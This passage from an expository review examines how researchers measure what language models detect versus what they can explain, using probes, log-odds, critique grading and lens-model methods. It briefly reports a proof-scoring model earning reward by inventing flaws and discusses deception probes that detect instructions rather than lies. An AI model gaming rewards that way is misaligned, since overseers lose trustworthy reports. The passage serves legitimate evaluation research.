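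Researchers can look for detection in what a model writes, in the probabilities of the answer words, or in its internal activations with a probe. Villuri and colleagues compared all three on their logical arguments. Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was 50 percent and its d′ was zero. Yet its log-odds of YES were higher for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89 percent of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7. The model still always answered YES because the log-odds never fell below zero, the point at which the answer would have changed to NO.

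| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer (accuracy) | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Log-odds (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Log-odds with a fitted cutoff (accuracy) | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Moving the cutoff fixed most of the small model's failure. The researchers fitted the cutoff on 29 of the 30 argument structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by almost the same amount, to 81.4 percent. The examples helped mainly by shifting all the log-odds down to center on zero, and they largely preserved the order. The largest model had a different problem, as 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. When the researchers restricted it to those two words, its accuracy was 94.3 percent.

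A model's stated confidence has been a poor substitute for log-odds. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence predicted whether a model would later commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A measure based on the model's probabilities showed no comparable difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) found that models' confidence ratings took only two values, and that answers were wrong about equally often with either.

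Log-odds capture only the model's immediate judgment. When Villuri and colleagues let the smallest model reason at length before answering, its accuracy rose to 90.2 percent, higher than any cutoff on its immediate log-odds achieved. A test without reasoning may therefore underestimate detection in models that normally reason first.

A better cutoff does not always recover most of what a probe finds. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers about speech recordings with what researchers can recover from the answer scores and from the internal states. On one set of recordings, a better decision rule raised Qwen2-Audio's score by 0.197 (where 1 is perfect), and a probe added a further 0.060. For Phi-4-MM, the better rule added 0.075 and the probe added a further 0.368. Unlike the small logic models, whose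 main fault was a badly placed cutoff, Phi-4-MM had answer scores that lacked much of the information in its internal states.

### Evidence of hidden knowledge

Probes can also test whether a model's internal states distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested this with four models on ten datasets in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. For Mistral 7B's answers to trivia questions, a probe reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score from the output probabilities and 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The probe did best at the words containing the answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer reply about the capital of Connecticut, and reached only 0.71 at the last token of the reply. Its advantage was smaller for Llama 3 8B, at 0.83 to 0.79 on the same dataset.

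A probe could do fairly well in this test just by recognizing hard questions, which a model often gets wrong. Orgad and colleagues also ran a test in which this would not help. They had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among its answers. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some types of question on which the model showed no preference for the right answer. The gain was minimal for questions that the model already answered mostly correctly.

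*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of comparison to define a model's knowledge. It pairs each right answer to a question with each wrong one, and the model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which a given score ranks the right answer higher. The knowledge is external if the score uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if the score can also use its internal states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers better than every external one.

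One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B was by far most likely to answer "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Gekhman and colleagues show two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, the probability that the model would call each answer true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

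Across about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe beat every external score for all three models. Its average relative advantage over the best external score was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama 3 8B to 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

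A badly placed cutoff can't explain this result, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But the researchers trained the probe on about 2,000 questions with known answers, while the external scores had no such training, so some of the probe's advantage may come from the labels. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 generated answers raised average accuracy only modestly, from 21.2 percent for the model's ordinary answers to 23.7 percent.

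### The inarticulate gap

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) measured a similar difference without probes. It used sentence pairs from 101 languages. The two sentences in a pair differ in one inflection, such as "Many details remain" and "Many details remains". In the direct test, a model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In the prompted test, the model sees both sentences, numbered, and has to reply with the number of the grammatical one. The inarticulate gap is the accuracy in the direct test minus the accuracy in the prompted test.

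In the seven languages with the most text on the web, this difference was 0.473 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model and 0.070 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The smaller model must have been nearly perfect in the direct test and close to guessing when asked. But base models have not yet been trained to follow instructions, and Chen and Jumelet treat these results as a baseline for difficulty with the question format. They define the inarticulate gap for post-trained models, where it fell from 0.228 to 0.038 over the same range of sizes.

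A small gap doesn't always mean that a model expresses what it has learned. In the languages with the least text, the gap was below 0.05 for both the smallest and the largest model, because even the direct test gave results not far above chance. Gemma 4 31B had a gap of −0.062 across all languages after post-training lowered its accuracy from 85.6 to 76.1 percent in the direct test, but only from 84.4 to 82.3 percent when asked.

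Despite the name, both tests measure only detection. The model can choose sentence 1 over sentence 2 without articulating the cue, which would require stating that "details" is plural and needs a plural verb.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The main objection to probe results is that a probe can find information that does not affect the model's answer, because it is trained to use anything in the internal states that predicts the label. This objection is weaker for log-odds, because they directly determine which of the two words the model is more likely to produce.

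Goel and colleagues found that probes could detect an error almost perfectly but barely predict whether the model would recover from it. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. Probes of the models' internal states distinguished the corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUC above 0.98. Among the corrupted problems, however, the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong.

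*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares two lists of internal features in Gemma 2 9B as it judges factual statements. One list ranks features by how closely they align with a truth probe, and the other by how strongly they affect the model's preference for "True" or "False". The top 100 of each list had 12 features in common. Chance would produce fewer than one, so the lists are related, but most of the features that align best with the probe are not among those that most affect the answer.

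Before asking whether the model uses the information, researchers need to check that the probe has found the property they meant to test. One control is to retrain the probe with shuffled labels. Its score should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, the original score may come from a mistake in the procedure, such as overlap between training and test cases.

Another control is a classifier given only the text, which shows how well the wording alone predicts the answer. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes predicted which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for classifiers given only the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same control and reports that probes outperformed it across most layers in three models, but notes that this does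 not rule out all influence of wording. Simple word counts can also separate two classes well without any access to a model, as they did in Laubrock's study of AI-written texts.

Villuri and colleagues' probe far exceeded their text-only classifiers, which reached 0.759 at best. But when they removed the premises, so that the model read only the conclusion, a probe still reached 0.817, probably because many of the altered conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. Some false conclusions used the same words as the true one in different roles. On these, probes reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, which is much better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

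The same researchers also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to what Orgad and colleagues did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe did (0.947 to 0.818). The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone could see were wrong. This is a serious concern for studies of long replies, but it probably matters less for Gekhman and colleagues, who compared short names given in answer to the same question.

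A probe should also work on material from sources it has not seen. Goel and colleagues held out whole problems, and in a separate test held out one of their five types of error. Laubrock kept each human text together with all the AI texts derived from it, so that a probe could not succeed by recognizing the topic. Orgad and colleagues tested their probes on different datasets, where they rarely did better than the model's output probabilities. The probes had apparently learned signals specific to certain kinds of task rather than a general signal of truth.

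The labels used to train a probe can be ambiguous. Some researchers train deception probes by contrasting an honest instruction with a deceptive one. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), such probes still separated the two instructions when the model's reply contained no statement that could be a lie. The probes had detected the instruction, which always accompanies the lie in ordinary training data. The paper also recommends varying which output symbol stands for which answer, because a probe may otherwise learn the symbol instead of the answer.

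None of these controls shows that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to intervene on the model's internal states. In steering, they add a vector to the internal state in the direction that separates the two classes, and measure how the log-odds of the answer change. A large enough push in almost any direction may change an answer, so Laubrock compared the effect with those of 50 random directions and 50 differences between random halves of the texts. Laubrock also checked how many of the altered states stayed within the range that real texts produce, since a model's response to a state that never occurs reveals little about its normal behavior. In activation patching, researchers replace the internal states at chosen positions with states from another run or another version of the model, and see whether the answer changes too.

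Villuri and colleagues found that their probe outperformed the log-odds by 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in the largest. They did not intervene on internal states, so this advantage is evidence that the models contained the information, but not that the models used it.

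## Scoring critiques and comparing them with detection

Researchers grade a critic's written critiques to find out how often it can name the flaws it detects. The critic in the earlier example flagged 80 of 100 flawed answers and 30 of 100 sound ones. Suppose its critiques name a real flaw in 52 of those 80 flawed answers. The raw explanation rate is 52 out of 80, or 65 percent.

This rate may be too harsh, because some of the 80 could be lucky guesses, which leave the critic with nothing to explain. A simple threshold model removes them. It assumes that the critic either truly detects a flaw or guesses, and that it guesses "flawed" equally often for undetected flaws and for sound answers, which here means 30 percent of the time. If T is the share of flawed answers in which the critic truly detects the flaw, then

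0.80 = T + 0.30 × (1 − T)

and T is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. The critic truly detected about 71 flaws and guessed right about 9 times. If all 52 valid critiques belong to true detections, the explanation rate rises to 73 percent.

The correction assumes a sharp line between detecting and guessing. Signal detection theory instead treats evidence as a matter of degree, and the two models can give different results. When researchers reworded the question in the earlier example, the critic flagged only 50 flawed answers and about 9 sound ones, but its sensitivity stayed the same. The threshold formula then gives 45 true detections instead of 71, even though the critic has only become more cautious. The formula also assumes that a guess never leads to a valid critique, which is doubtful for long answers that contain several things to object to. It is safer to report both the rate at which the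 critic flags flawed answers and the rate at which it flags sound ones.

### How grading choices create false gaps

Saunders and colleagues put the word "Yes" before each forced critique, so the model wrote it as if it had already found the answer flawed. A forced critique shows what the model can say when it must criticize, but a perfect answer has no flaws, so any critique of it is false. The share of valid critiques therefore depends on how many answers were flawed.

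Other tests require a critique only when the model reports an error. In one prompt from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), the model must either stop at the first error, quote it and explain it, or call the solution entirely correct. A cautious critic therefore writes few critiques. If researchers measure its detection with log-odds, which don't depend on the cutoff, it may rank answers very well and still appear unable to explain most flaws. The reworded critic could explain at most 50 flaws but would still have an AUC of 0.83.

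Scores also depend on which part of the reply graders read. *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven reasoning models on requests for recommendations that contained faulty premises. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses (21 percent), the model noted the faulty premise in its reasoning but left it out of the final answer. A grader who reads only the final answer would record a failure to explain a flaw that the model had already put into words.

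*Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) excludes replies from which the researchers could not extract a final critique score, usually because the reply ran too long. The share of excluded replies differed greatly between training methods, so the researchers report it and treat methods as fairly comparable only if they exclude similar shares. If long replies come mostly from hard problems, excluding them makes the critiques look better than they would on the full set.

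#### One critique or several

In the story example from the first section, two of the model's eight critiques were valid. A test that draws one critique at random would usually fail the model, while a test that passes it if any of the eight is valid would give it full credit. Neither test is wrong, but a researcher who compares a single random critique with the model's best verdict will find a gap that a few more attempts might close. Allowing many attempts can instead give the model too much credit, because a critic can list every conceivable objection until one happens to be valid.

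The answer key can also leave out important errors. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians annotate 888 proofs written by models. Many benchmarks record only the first error in a solution, but these proofs often contained small slips before the fatal error. The annotators therefore checked each proof in full and marked which errors were fatal and which were recoverable. If the key had listed only the first slip, a critic that identified the fatal error would have received no credit.

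#### Who grades

When the labelers in the 2022 study compared critiques, they agreed with one another about 75 percent of the time, no more often than when they compared answers. They also overlooked flaws. They found something to criticize in 54 percent of the model's summaries without help, and in 78 percent when they were shown the model's critiques. So whether a summary counted as sound or flawed could depend on whether the labeler had help.

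A program with an answer key avoids this, but only if the key is correct. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), specialists checked 56 problems from CritPt, a physics benchmark, and found errors in 21. GPT-5.6-Sol Max had scored 32 percent on the full set of 70 problems, and it scored 87.5 percent on the 54 that the specialists kept or repaired. Scoring against a faulty reference answer would have penalized a critic for correctly objecting to it.

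A correct final answer does not guarantee a sound solution either. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), an AI critic examined 195 solutions with correct final answers and rejected 181. Human reviewers checked eight of these rejections and agreed with all of them. The sample is small, and the researchers had selected the solutions for audit, so the result doesn't show how common bad reasoning is. But labeling all 195 solutions as sound would have meant counting 181 false alarms, most of which may have been valid critiques.

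Models seem to need something to compare a critique with in order to grade it well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, labeled 49 critiques by hand and tested two ways of grading them automatically. Asked directly whether a critique was correct, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 percent of the time and GPT-5 mini 49 percent. When the models instead measured how far the critique's core points overlapped with those of a human critique, these figures rose to 92 and 86 percent. With only 49 cases the exact figures are unreliable, but the improvement is large. Kong and colleagues gave their model grader the experts' full analysis of each proof, and it agreed with expert assessments 96.7 percent of the time.

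Without a reference, a grader may accept an objection because it is detailed. On programming problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, critics sometimes traced the execution of correct code step by step, made a mistake, and rejected the code. A grader would have to redo the trace to notice the mistake.

#### Validity, severity and coverage

The least demanding standard, validity, requires only that the flaw be real and specific. The grading instructions in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) give no credit for calling a problem "unreasonable" or "flawed" without naming the contradiction. Yang and Wang add an intermediate measure. In one of their tests, they separately score whether a model detects a planted error, whether it locates the first wrong step, and whether it raises a false alarm about the clean solution.

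A valid critique can still be trivial. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. The argument for the answer failed in only two. The other errors were in steps the model later repaired or never used, in side remarks, or in calculations that didn't affect the result. A critic that named any of the 24 errors would be correct, so scoring critiques on validity alone would give equal credit for finding a harmless slip and finding a broken argument.

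Coverage is the share of known flaws that the critic names. It depends heavily on who made the list, since the critic gets no credit for naming a real flaw that the human annotators missed. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reasons for preferring one response with lists of three to seven reasons drawn from human explanations. Each model reason could match at most one human reason, so a single broad complaint could not count several times. But models were limited to a fixed number of reasons, such as five. With that limit, a model could score at most 71 percent on a list of seven, even if it made no mistakes.

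A more practical standard is whether the critique leads to a better answer. *RealCritic* (2025) applied this standard only to wrong solutions. Critiques by Llama 3.1 70B led to correct answers for 85 percent of the grade-school math solutions but only 19 percent of the Olympiad solutions. A critic may identify the faulty step in an Olympiad solution but be unable to correct it, so a low score can reflect weak problem-solving rather than a failure to explain the error. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests replies to people in crisis, found a similar difference between describing a fault and fixing it. When researchers gave models their own accounts of what their replies had lacked, the new replies met the criterion only 53.2 percent of the time.

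### The original measurement

To compare verdicts and critiques on the same scale, Saunders and colleagues first made sure that both came from the same model. They trained it jointly to answer questions, judge whether an answer had flaws, write critiques, judge whether a critique was valid and helpful, and revise answers with or without a critique. Joint training meant that any information the model had about a mistake in one role should also be available to it in the others. *RL4F* (2023) later used a separate, much smaller critic alongside GPT-3. This takes less compute, but a difference between verdicts and critiques from two models may only reflect differences in what the models have learned.

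In the main task, topic-based summarization, the model summarized one aspect of a text. For example, the model was asked for the setting of a story about a quiet king and answered that it was a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the setting is a video game, since the story ends with thanks to "Minecraft Steve". The dataset contained more than 6,000 questions and summaries on over 2,000 passages, and human labelers wrote examples of each task for training. The researchers trained five models of different ability in this way.

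They also used four synthetic tasks, in which a program could check both answers and critiques:

| Task | What a valid critique must name |
|---|---|
| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT (choosing true or false for each variable so that a logical formula holds) | A clause of the formula that does not hold |
| Alphabetizing a list of words | A missing or extra word, or two neighboring words in the wrong order |
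| RACE (several reading comprehension questions about one passage) | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer |

The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. To choose by verdict, they kept the answer that the model gave a lower flaw score. To choose by critique, they had the model write one critique of each answer. A person, or the program on synthetic tasks, judged whether each critique was valid, and people also rated how severe the flaw was. The researchers then kept the answer with the less damaging critique. The critique–discrimination gap (CD gap) is the quality of the answers chosen by verdict minus the quality of those chosen by critique.

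Unlike scoring answers one at a time, choosing between two answers needs no cutoff, so a model that tends to score high and one that tends to score low can get the same result. Both answers are also to the same question, so recognizing hard questions doesn't help the model choose.

#### The arithmetic

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and its two answers to each question are independent. Both answers are right in 36 percent of pairs (0.6 × 0.6) and both are wrong in 16 percent. In the remaining 48 percent, one is right and one is wrong, and only there does the choice matter. If q is the probability of choosing the right answer from such a mixed pair, then

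selection accuracy = 0.36 + 0.48q

| How the answer is chosen | q | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | 60.0% |
| By the model's critiques | 0.70 | 69.6% |
| By the model's verdict | 0.85 | 76.8% |
| Perfectly | 1.00 | 84.0% |

The CD gap in this example is 76.8 − 69.6, or 7.2 percentage points. Saunders and colleagues often report a win rate instead, which is how often the chosen answer beats a random one from the same model, counting a tie as half a win. On tasks with right and wrong answers, using win rates halves every difference, so the gap here would be 3.6 points.

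The size of the gap depends on more than the critic. For a model that is right with probability p, the gap is

CD gap = 2p(1 − p) × (q by verdict − q by critique)

If the model's accuracy rose to 90 percent and both values of q stayed the same, the gap would fall from 7.2 to 2.7 points, because mixed pairs would be rarer. The calculated gap also depends on the independence assumption. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones right. Its average is still 60 percent, but only 30 percent of its pairs would be mixed, and the gap would be 4.5 points. A shrinking gap is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at explaining what it detects, unless the researchers also report q.

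#### What the study found

Verdicts beat critiques on summarization and 3-SAT, but critiques did better on addition and RACE. An appendix also lists alphabetizing among the tasks with a negative gap. On summarization, the gap was about the same for weak and strong models. On most of the synthetic tasks, it may have narrowed as models improved, but on RACE it moved the other way. The researchers concluded that the gap depends on the task and found no clear evidence that critiques were catching up with verdicts.

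They also checked whether a single critique was too strict a test. Using the critique that the model rated most helpful out of eight improved the selection of summaries. Showing a person all eight improved it further, though it still seemed worse than selection by the model's own verdict. Giving the model only one attempt therefore explains part of the gap on summarization but probably not all of it.

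### Why critiques can beat verdicts

A model can explain more flaws than it detects because choosing by critique also uses the grader, who knows or can work out whether a critique is valid. The model can try a critique it has little confidence in, and the grader will reject it if it is wrong. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a small search against the truth, which the model does not get when it only gives a verdict.

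A critic that can't detect flaws at all shows the effect most clearly. Its verdicts lead to the right choice in half of mixed pairs. Suppose its random complaints about flawed answers hit a real flaw 20 percent of the time. A perfect grader never accepts a complaint about a sound answer, so these hits always lead to the right choice, and the choice is random in the other 80 percent of pairs. Choices based on the critic's complaints are therefore right 60 percent of the time. If 60 percent of answers are correct, as before, this critic has no ability to detect flaws but still has a CD gap of −4.8 points.

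The critic with 80 hits and 30 false alarms has a similar advantage. It writes valid critiques for 52 percent of flawed answers, and if the rest of its critiques fail, tossing a coin for the other 48 percent brings q to 0.76. Its yes-or-no verdicts give a slightly lower q of 0.75, because it flags only the flawed answer in 56 percent of mixed pairs, only the sound one in 6 percent, and both or neither in 38 percent. The gap is about −0.5 points, even though the critic failed to explain 28 of the flaws it flagged. With its graded scores, which have an AUC of 0.83, the gap would be +3.4 points. The sign of the gap can therefore depend on whether researchers use yes-or-no verdicts or graded scores.

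To remove the grader's contribution, researchers can let the model judge its own critiques. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this would turn the negative gaps on the synthetic tasks positive, but did not test it. They ran a related test on pairs of honest and deliberately misleading summaries. The largest model wrote several critiques of each summary and estimated how helpful each critique was. The highest estimate served as the summary's flaw score. The honest summary had the lower score more often as the number of critiques grew, but the accuracy of this method leveled off below that of the model's direct verdict.

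Even without a grader, critiques could outperform detection, because writing a critique may help the model think, as a chain of thought does, and writing several critiques uses far more computation than giving a single verdict.

### Why verdicts can win through a shortcut

A positive gap suggests that the model detects flaws it doesn't explain, but its verdict may not be based on those flaws. The model could instead be recognizing a careless labeler's style, a shortcut that Saunders and colleagues suggest. In the selection test, the model had written both summaries, so this shortcut would work only if traces of a labeler's style survived in the model's imitation and still correlated with mistakes. The verdict could also rely on features that don't depend on who wrote the summary, such as length or vagueness, if bad summaries tended to be longer or vaguer.

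Training in critique writing can't close a gap created by this kind of shortcut, because the cue is not a flaw. The CD gap compares verdicts with critiques, so it can't show whether the model could have put its cue into words.

Errors in the human labels can also widen the gap. A person who reads a critique may notice a subtle flaw that the people rating the summary missed. That person then rejects a summary the raters consider good, and the critique is marked down for finding a real flaw. The model's verdict is affected less because the model learned it from labelers who tended to miss the same flaws.

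The synthetic tasks avoid human error, and Saunders and colleagues say that recognizing an author can't explain the results. The positive gap on 3-SAT is therefore better evidence that a model can detect an error it can't point out, though the model might still have identified wrong solutions by some statistical regularity in them. But 3-SAT is very different from the work people want AI critics to do.

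### Verdicts and critiques in newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the original measurement with current models. But in several studies from 2025 and 2026 that score verdicts and reasons on the same material, many correct verdicts come with wrong or incomplete reasons.

The most direct comparison is by Kong and colleagues, who gave 11 models the annotated proofs. They scored each model's verdicts alone, then again with the requirement that its explanation match the experts' analysis. On invalid proofs, this requirement lowered the average score by 12.3 points.

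| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with a matching explanation | Ratio of the two | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 73.3% | 55.1% | 75% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 79% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 80% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 92% | 3.6% |

The ratios are approximate because the grader scored explanations on four levels. Claude Opus 4.8 seems to explain its rejections best, but it also rejected the fewest proofs. The four models have similar sensitivity, with a d′ between about 1.3 and 1.5, and differ mainly in how readily they reject a proof. If a model rejects only proofs with obvious errors, its rejections should be easier to explain. Using the threshold model to remove lucky guesses raises the rates to about 83 percent for GPT-5.5-xhigh and about 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, so guessing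 alone doesn't account for the difference between them.

These results are not a CD gap, because Kong and colleagues credited an explanation only when the verdict was also correct. On an invalid proof, a model's explanation could therefore lower its score but not raise it. In the 2022 design, a model that wrongly judged an answer sound could still score by writing a valid critique of it.

Guessing is a bigger problem when a model has to choose between two responses. In one example from Wang, Wang and colleagues, a model correctly chose one of two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. Its critique was that both were factually correct but the better one had more structure, while the human critique was that the other account contained historical errors. Across a set of such comparisons, 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with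 flawed critiques. This mismatch was very rare on math problems, where a model is unlikely to reach the right answer by luck. A model that can identify the better response in 60 percent of pairs and guesses in the rest will choose correctly 80 percent of the time, and a quarter of its correct choices will be luck. Guessing could therefore produce mismatches of the size the study found, without any hidden knowledge.

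Wang, Liu and colleagues found that models with similar verdicts can differ greatly in their reasons. In one case, o3 and o3-mini compared sets of advertisements that had to mention a product called "Tips" and stay under 100 characters. Both chose the set that human experts preferred. o3 noticed that the other set was too long and never named the product. o3-mini praised the winner's emoji and its heading, which claimed that the ads were under 100 characters, but did not check the length. Over the whole test, the two models chose about equally well, but o3-mini matched almost 50 percent fewer of the human reasons. The best of the 19 models tested matched only about 40 percent of the human reasons. That figure partly reflects the limit on the number of reasons and the choices of the people who wrote the lists, but these affected o3 and o3-mini equally, so they can't explain the difference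 between the two.

A model's reasons can also improve without its verdicts becoming more accurate. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that a model trained only to score proofs correctly can earn full reward while inventing flaws. When they also rewarded it for identifying real flaws, the average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 (on a 0 to 1 scale), while the accuracy of its scores didn't change. The model that graded the analyses had also supplied the reward, so some of the improvement may reflect that grader's biases.

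#### Benchmarking without an answer key

All of these comparisons require knowing which answers are flawed. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, propose a test for problems too hard for people to solve or check as a whole. They call an answer critique-resilient if no critic can produce a specific objection that holds up under examination. People then judge individual objections, for example by deciding whether a counterexample refutes one step of a proof.

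In their experiment, eight models each wrote one question, and an answer to it, in each of 44 areas of mathematics. If another model found a valid fault with the question or its answer, the researchers dropped the question. The other models then answered the questions that were kept, and the model that wrote the question either accepted each answer or wrote a critique of it. The two models could debate the critique for up to five turns each, and then the remaining models voted on it. If the vote was not unanimous, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

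The critique is optional. It succeeds if at least one of its claims identifies a real and substantial error, even if others are mistaken. It fails if it raises only minor issues or misidentifies why the answer is wrong. A critic that detects a flaw but misdiagnoses it therefore gets no credit, and the flawed answer stands.

The authors accepted 1,201 of the 1,819 answers and wrote critiques of the other 618. The AI judges unanimously upheld 566 of these critiques and rejected 10, so people had to settle only a few dozen. The resulting ranking of the models as problem solvers largely matched their results on three mathematics competitions.

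Marro and colleagues argue that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. They treated the judgments of a stronger model, GPT-5.4-high, as correct. It judged 16 to 99 percent of answers correct, depending on the model, but agreed with every model on 88 to 96 percent of critiques. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, answered only 16 percent of the questions correctly but agreed with GPT-5.4-high on 95 percent of critiques.

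These high agreement rates do not show that GPT-3.5 can tell valid critiques from invalid ones. The paper also reports F1 scores, which ignore cases where both sides give the negative verdict. For all eight models, the F1 scores are almost exactly what the agreement rates would produce if there had been no such cases. Without such cases, a model that always gave the positive verdict would score just as well.

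The benchmark also can't measure how many flaws the critics miss. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the critic overlooked an error, and the outcome is the same in both cases. Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question. GPT-5.4-high judged 160 of 3,779 pairs incompatible, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was probably wrong. The rate was 14 to 18 percent in pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4 percent in pairs from the four strongest models. Two strong models could still make the same mistake, and this check would not find it.

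The benchmark can't be used to calculate a CD gap because the critics never gave a separate flaw score. Davidson and colleagues measured a related gap, between generating a fact and verifying it. As the models in their experiments learned invented facts, they could reliably confirm an answer before they could produce it. Tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 on real facts, such as old basketball scores, showed a similar pattern. Davidson and colleagues did not ask for critiques, but their result suggests one way a CD gap could arise. A model could reject a wrong basketball score and still be unable to supply the right one, so it would fail any test that, like RACE, requires a critique to include the correction.

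## Finding the cues that drive a decision and checking whether they are mentioned

Researchers can find the cues behind an AI critic's verdicts by collecting many verdicts and estimating how much each cue affects them, or by changing one cue in an input and seeing whether the verdict changes. Once they know that a cue matters, they can check whether the model mentions it.

### Policy capturing for a model

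The procedure is much the same as for the Plymouth doctors. Suppose researchers want to know what an AI critic relies on when it judges summaries. They list candidate cues, such as the summary's length and the number of names in it that don't appear in the source text. They build or collect a few hundred summaries that vary on these cues, have the critic judge each one, and use regression to find the weights that best predict its verdicts. If they rescale every cue to have the same spread, they can compare the weights directly. A weight of 0.9 for length and 0.3 for unmatched names would mean a typical difference in length moves the verdict three times as much as a typical difference in the number of unmatched names.

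Some of this is easier with a model than with a doctor. A model can judge each case in a new conversation, so one verdict can't influence the next. It can also judge thousands of cases, and researchers can use the log-odds of its verdicts as the outcome instead of a yes or no.

A regression with many cues will fit some of the noise in the data, so researchers have to test the formula on new cases. Doherty and colleagues describe a study of hiring decisions by 16 insurance agency managers, with 66 cues describing each case. The company supplied 360 case files, and the researchers set aside 160 for testing. The correlation between the formulas' predictions and the managers' judgments in this test ranged from 0.45 to 0.70.

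#### Independent cues or realistic cases

In real summaries, cues are often correlated. Longer summaries usually contain more names, for example. If two cues are strongly correlated, it is hard to tell from a regression which one the critic uses. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times as large as with independent cues, so researchers need more than five times as many cases to get the same precision. The Plymouth researchers avoided this problem by generating patients at random.

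Random generation can produce cases that would never occur, and judges may treat artificial cases differently from real ones. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* compared how nurses judged written cases and physically simulated patients. The nurses were just as consistent with the simulated patients but less accurate, because their use of the vital signs matched the actual risks less well. A formula fitted to their judgments of the written cases would have poorly described how they judged the simulated patients.

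The same could happen with a model. A profile that lists an applicant's income on its own line draws attention to it, but the model might overlook the same income in a ten-page file. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the weights from cases with independent cues and then check how well they predict the model's decisions on real documents.

### The lens model equation

Captured weights describe the judge's side of the lens model. Researchers can fit a second formula that predicts the hidden fact from the same cues, and the lens model equation combines the two formulas to explain how accurate the judge is. In an example from *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, physicians judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, and the hidden fact was how many months each patient survived. The equation is

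r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r_a | Achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the facts |
| R_e | How well the cues predict the facts |
| R_s | How well the cues predict the judgments, which is high if the judge uses the listed cues consistently |
| G | The correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which is high if the judge weights the cues as the facts warrant |
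| C | The correlation between the parts of the facts and of the judgments that the formulas leave unexplained |

The two square roots measure how large the unexplained parts are.

Suppose that R_e is 0.8, R_s is 0.7 and C is 0.1. The square roots are 0.6 and about 0.71, so the second term of the equation adds only about 0.04. For a judge with a G of 0.5, the first term is 0.28 and achievement is about 0.32. For a judge with a G of 0.95, the first term is about 0.53 and achievement is about 0.57. The two judges have the same cues and are equally consistent, so the difference comes entirely from how they weight the cues. Perfect weighting would raise achievement only to about 0.60, because the cues are imperfect and the judges are inconsistent.

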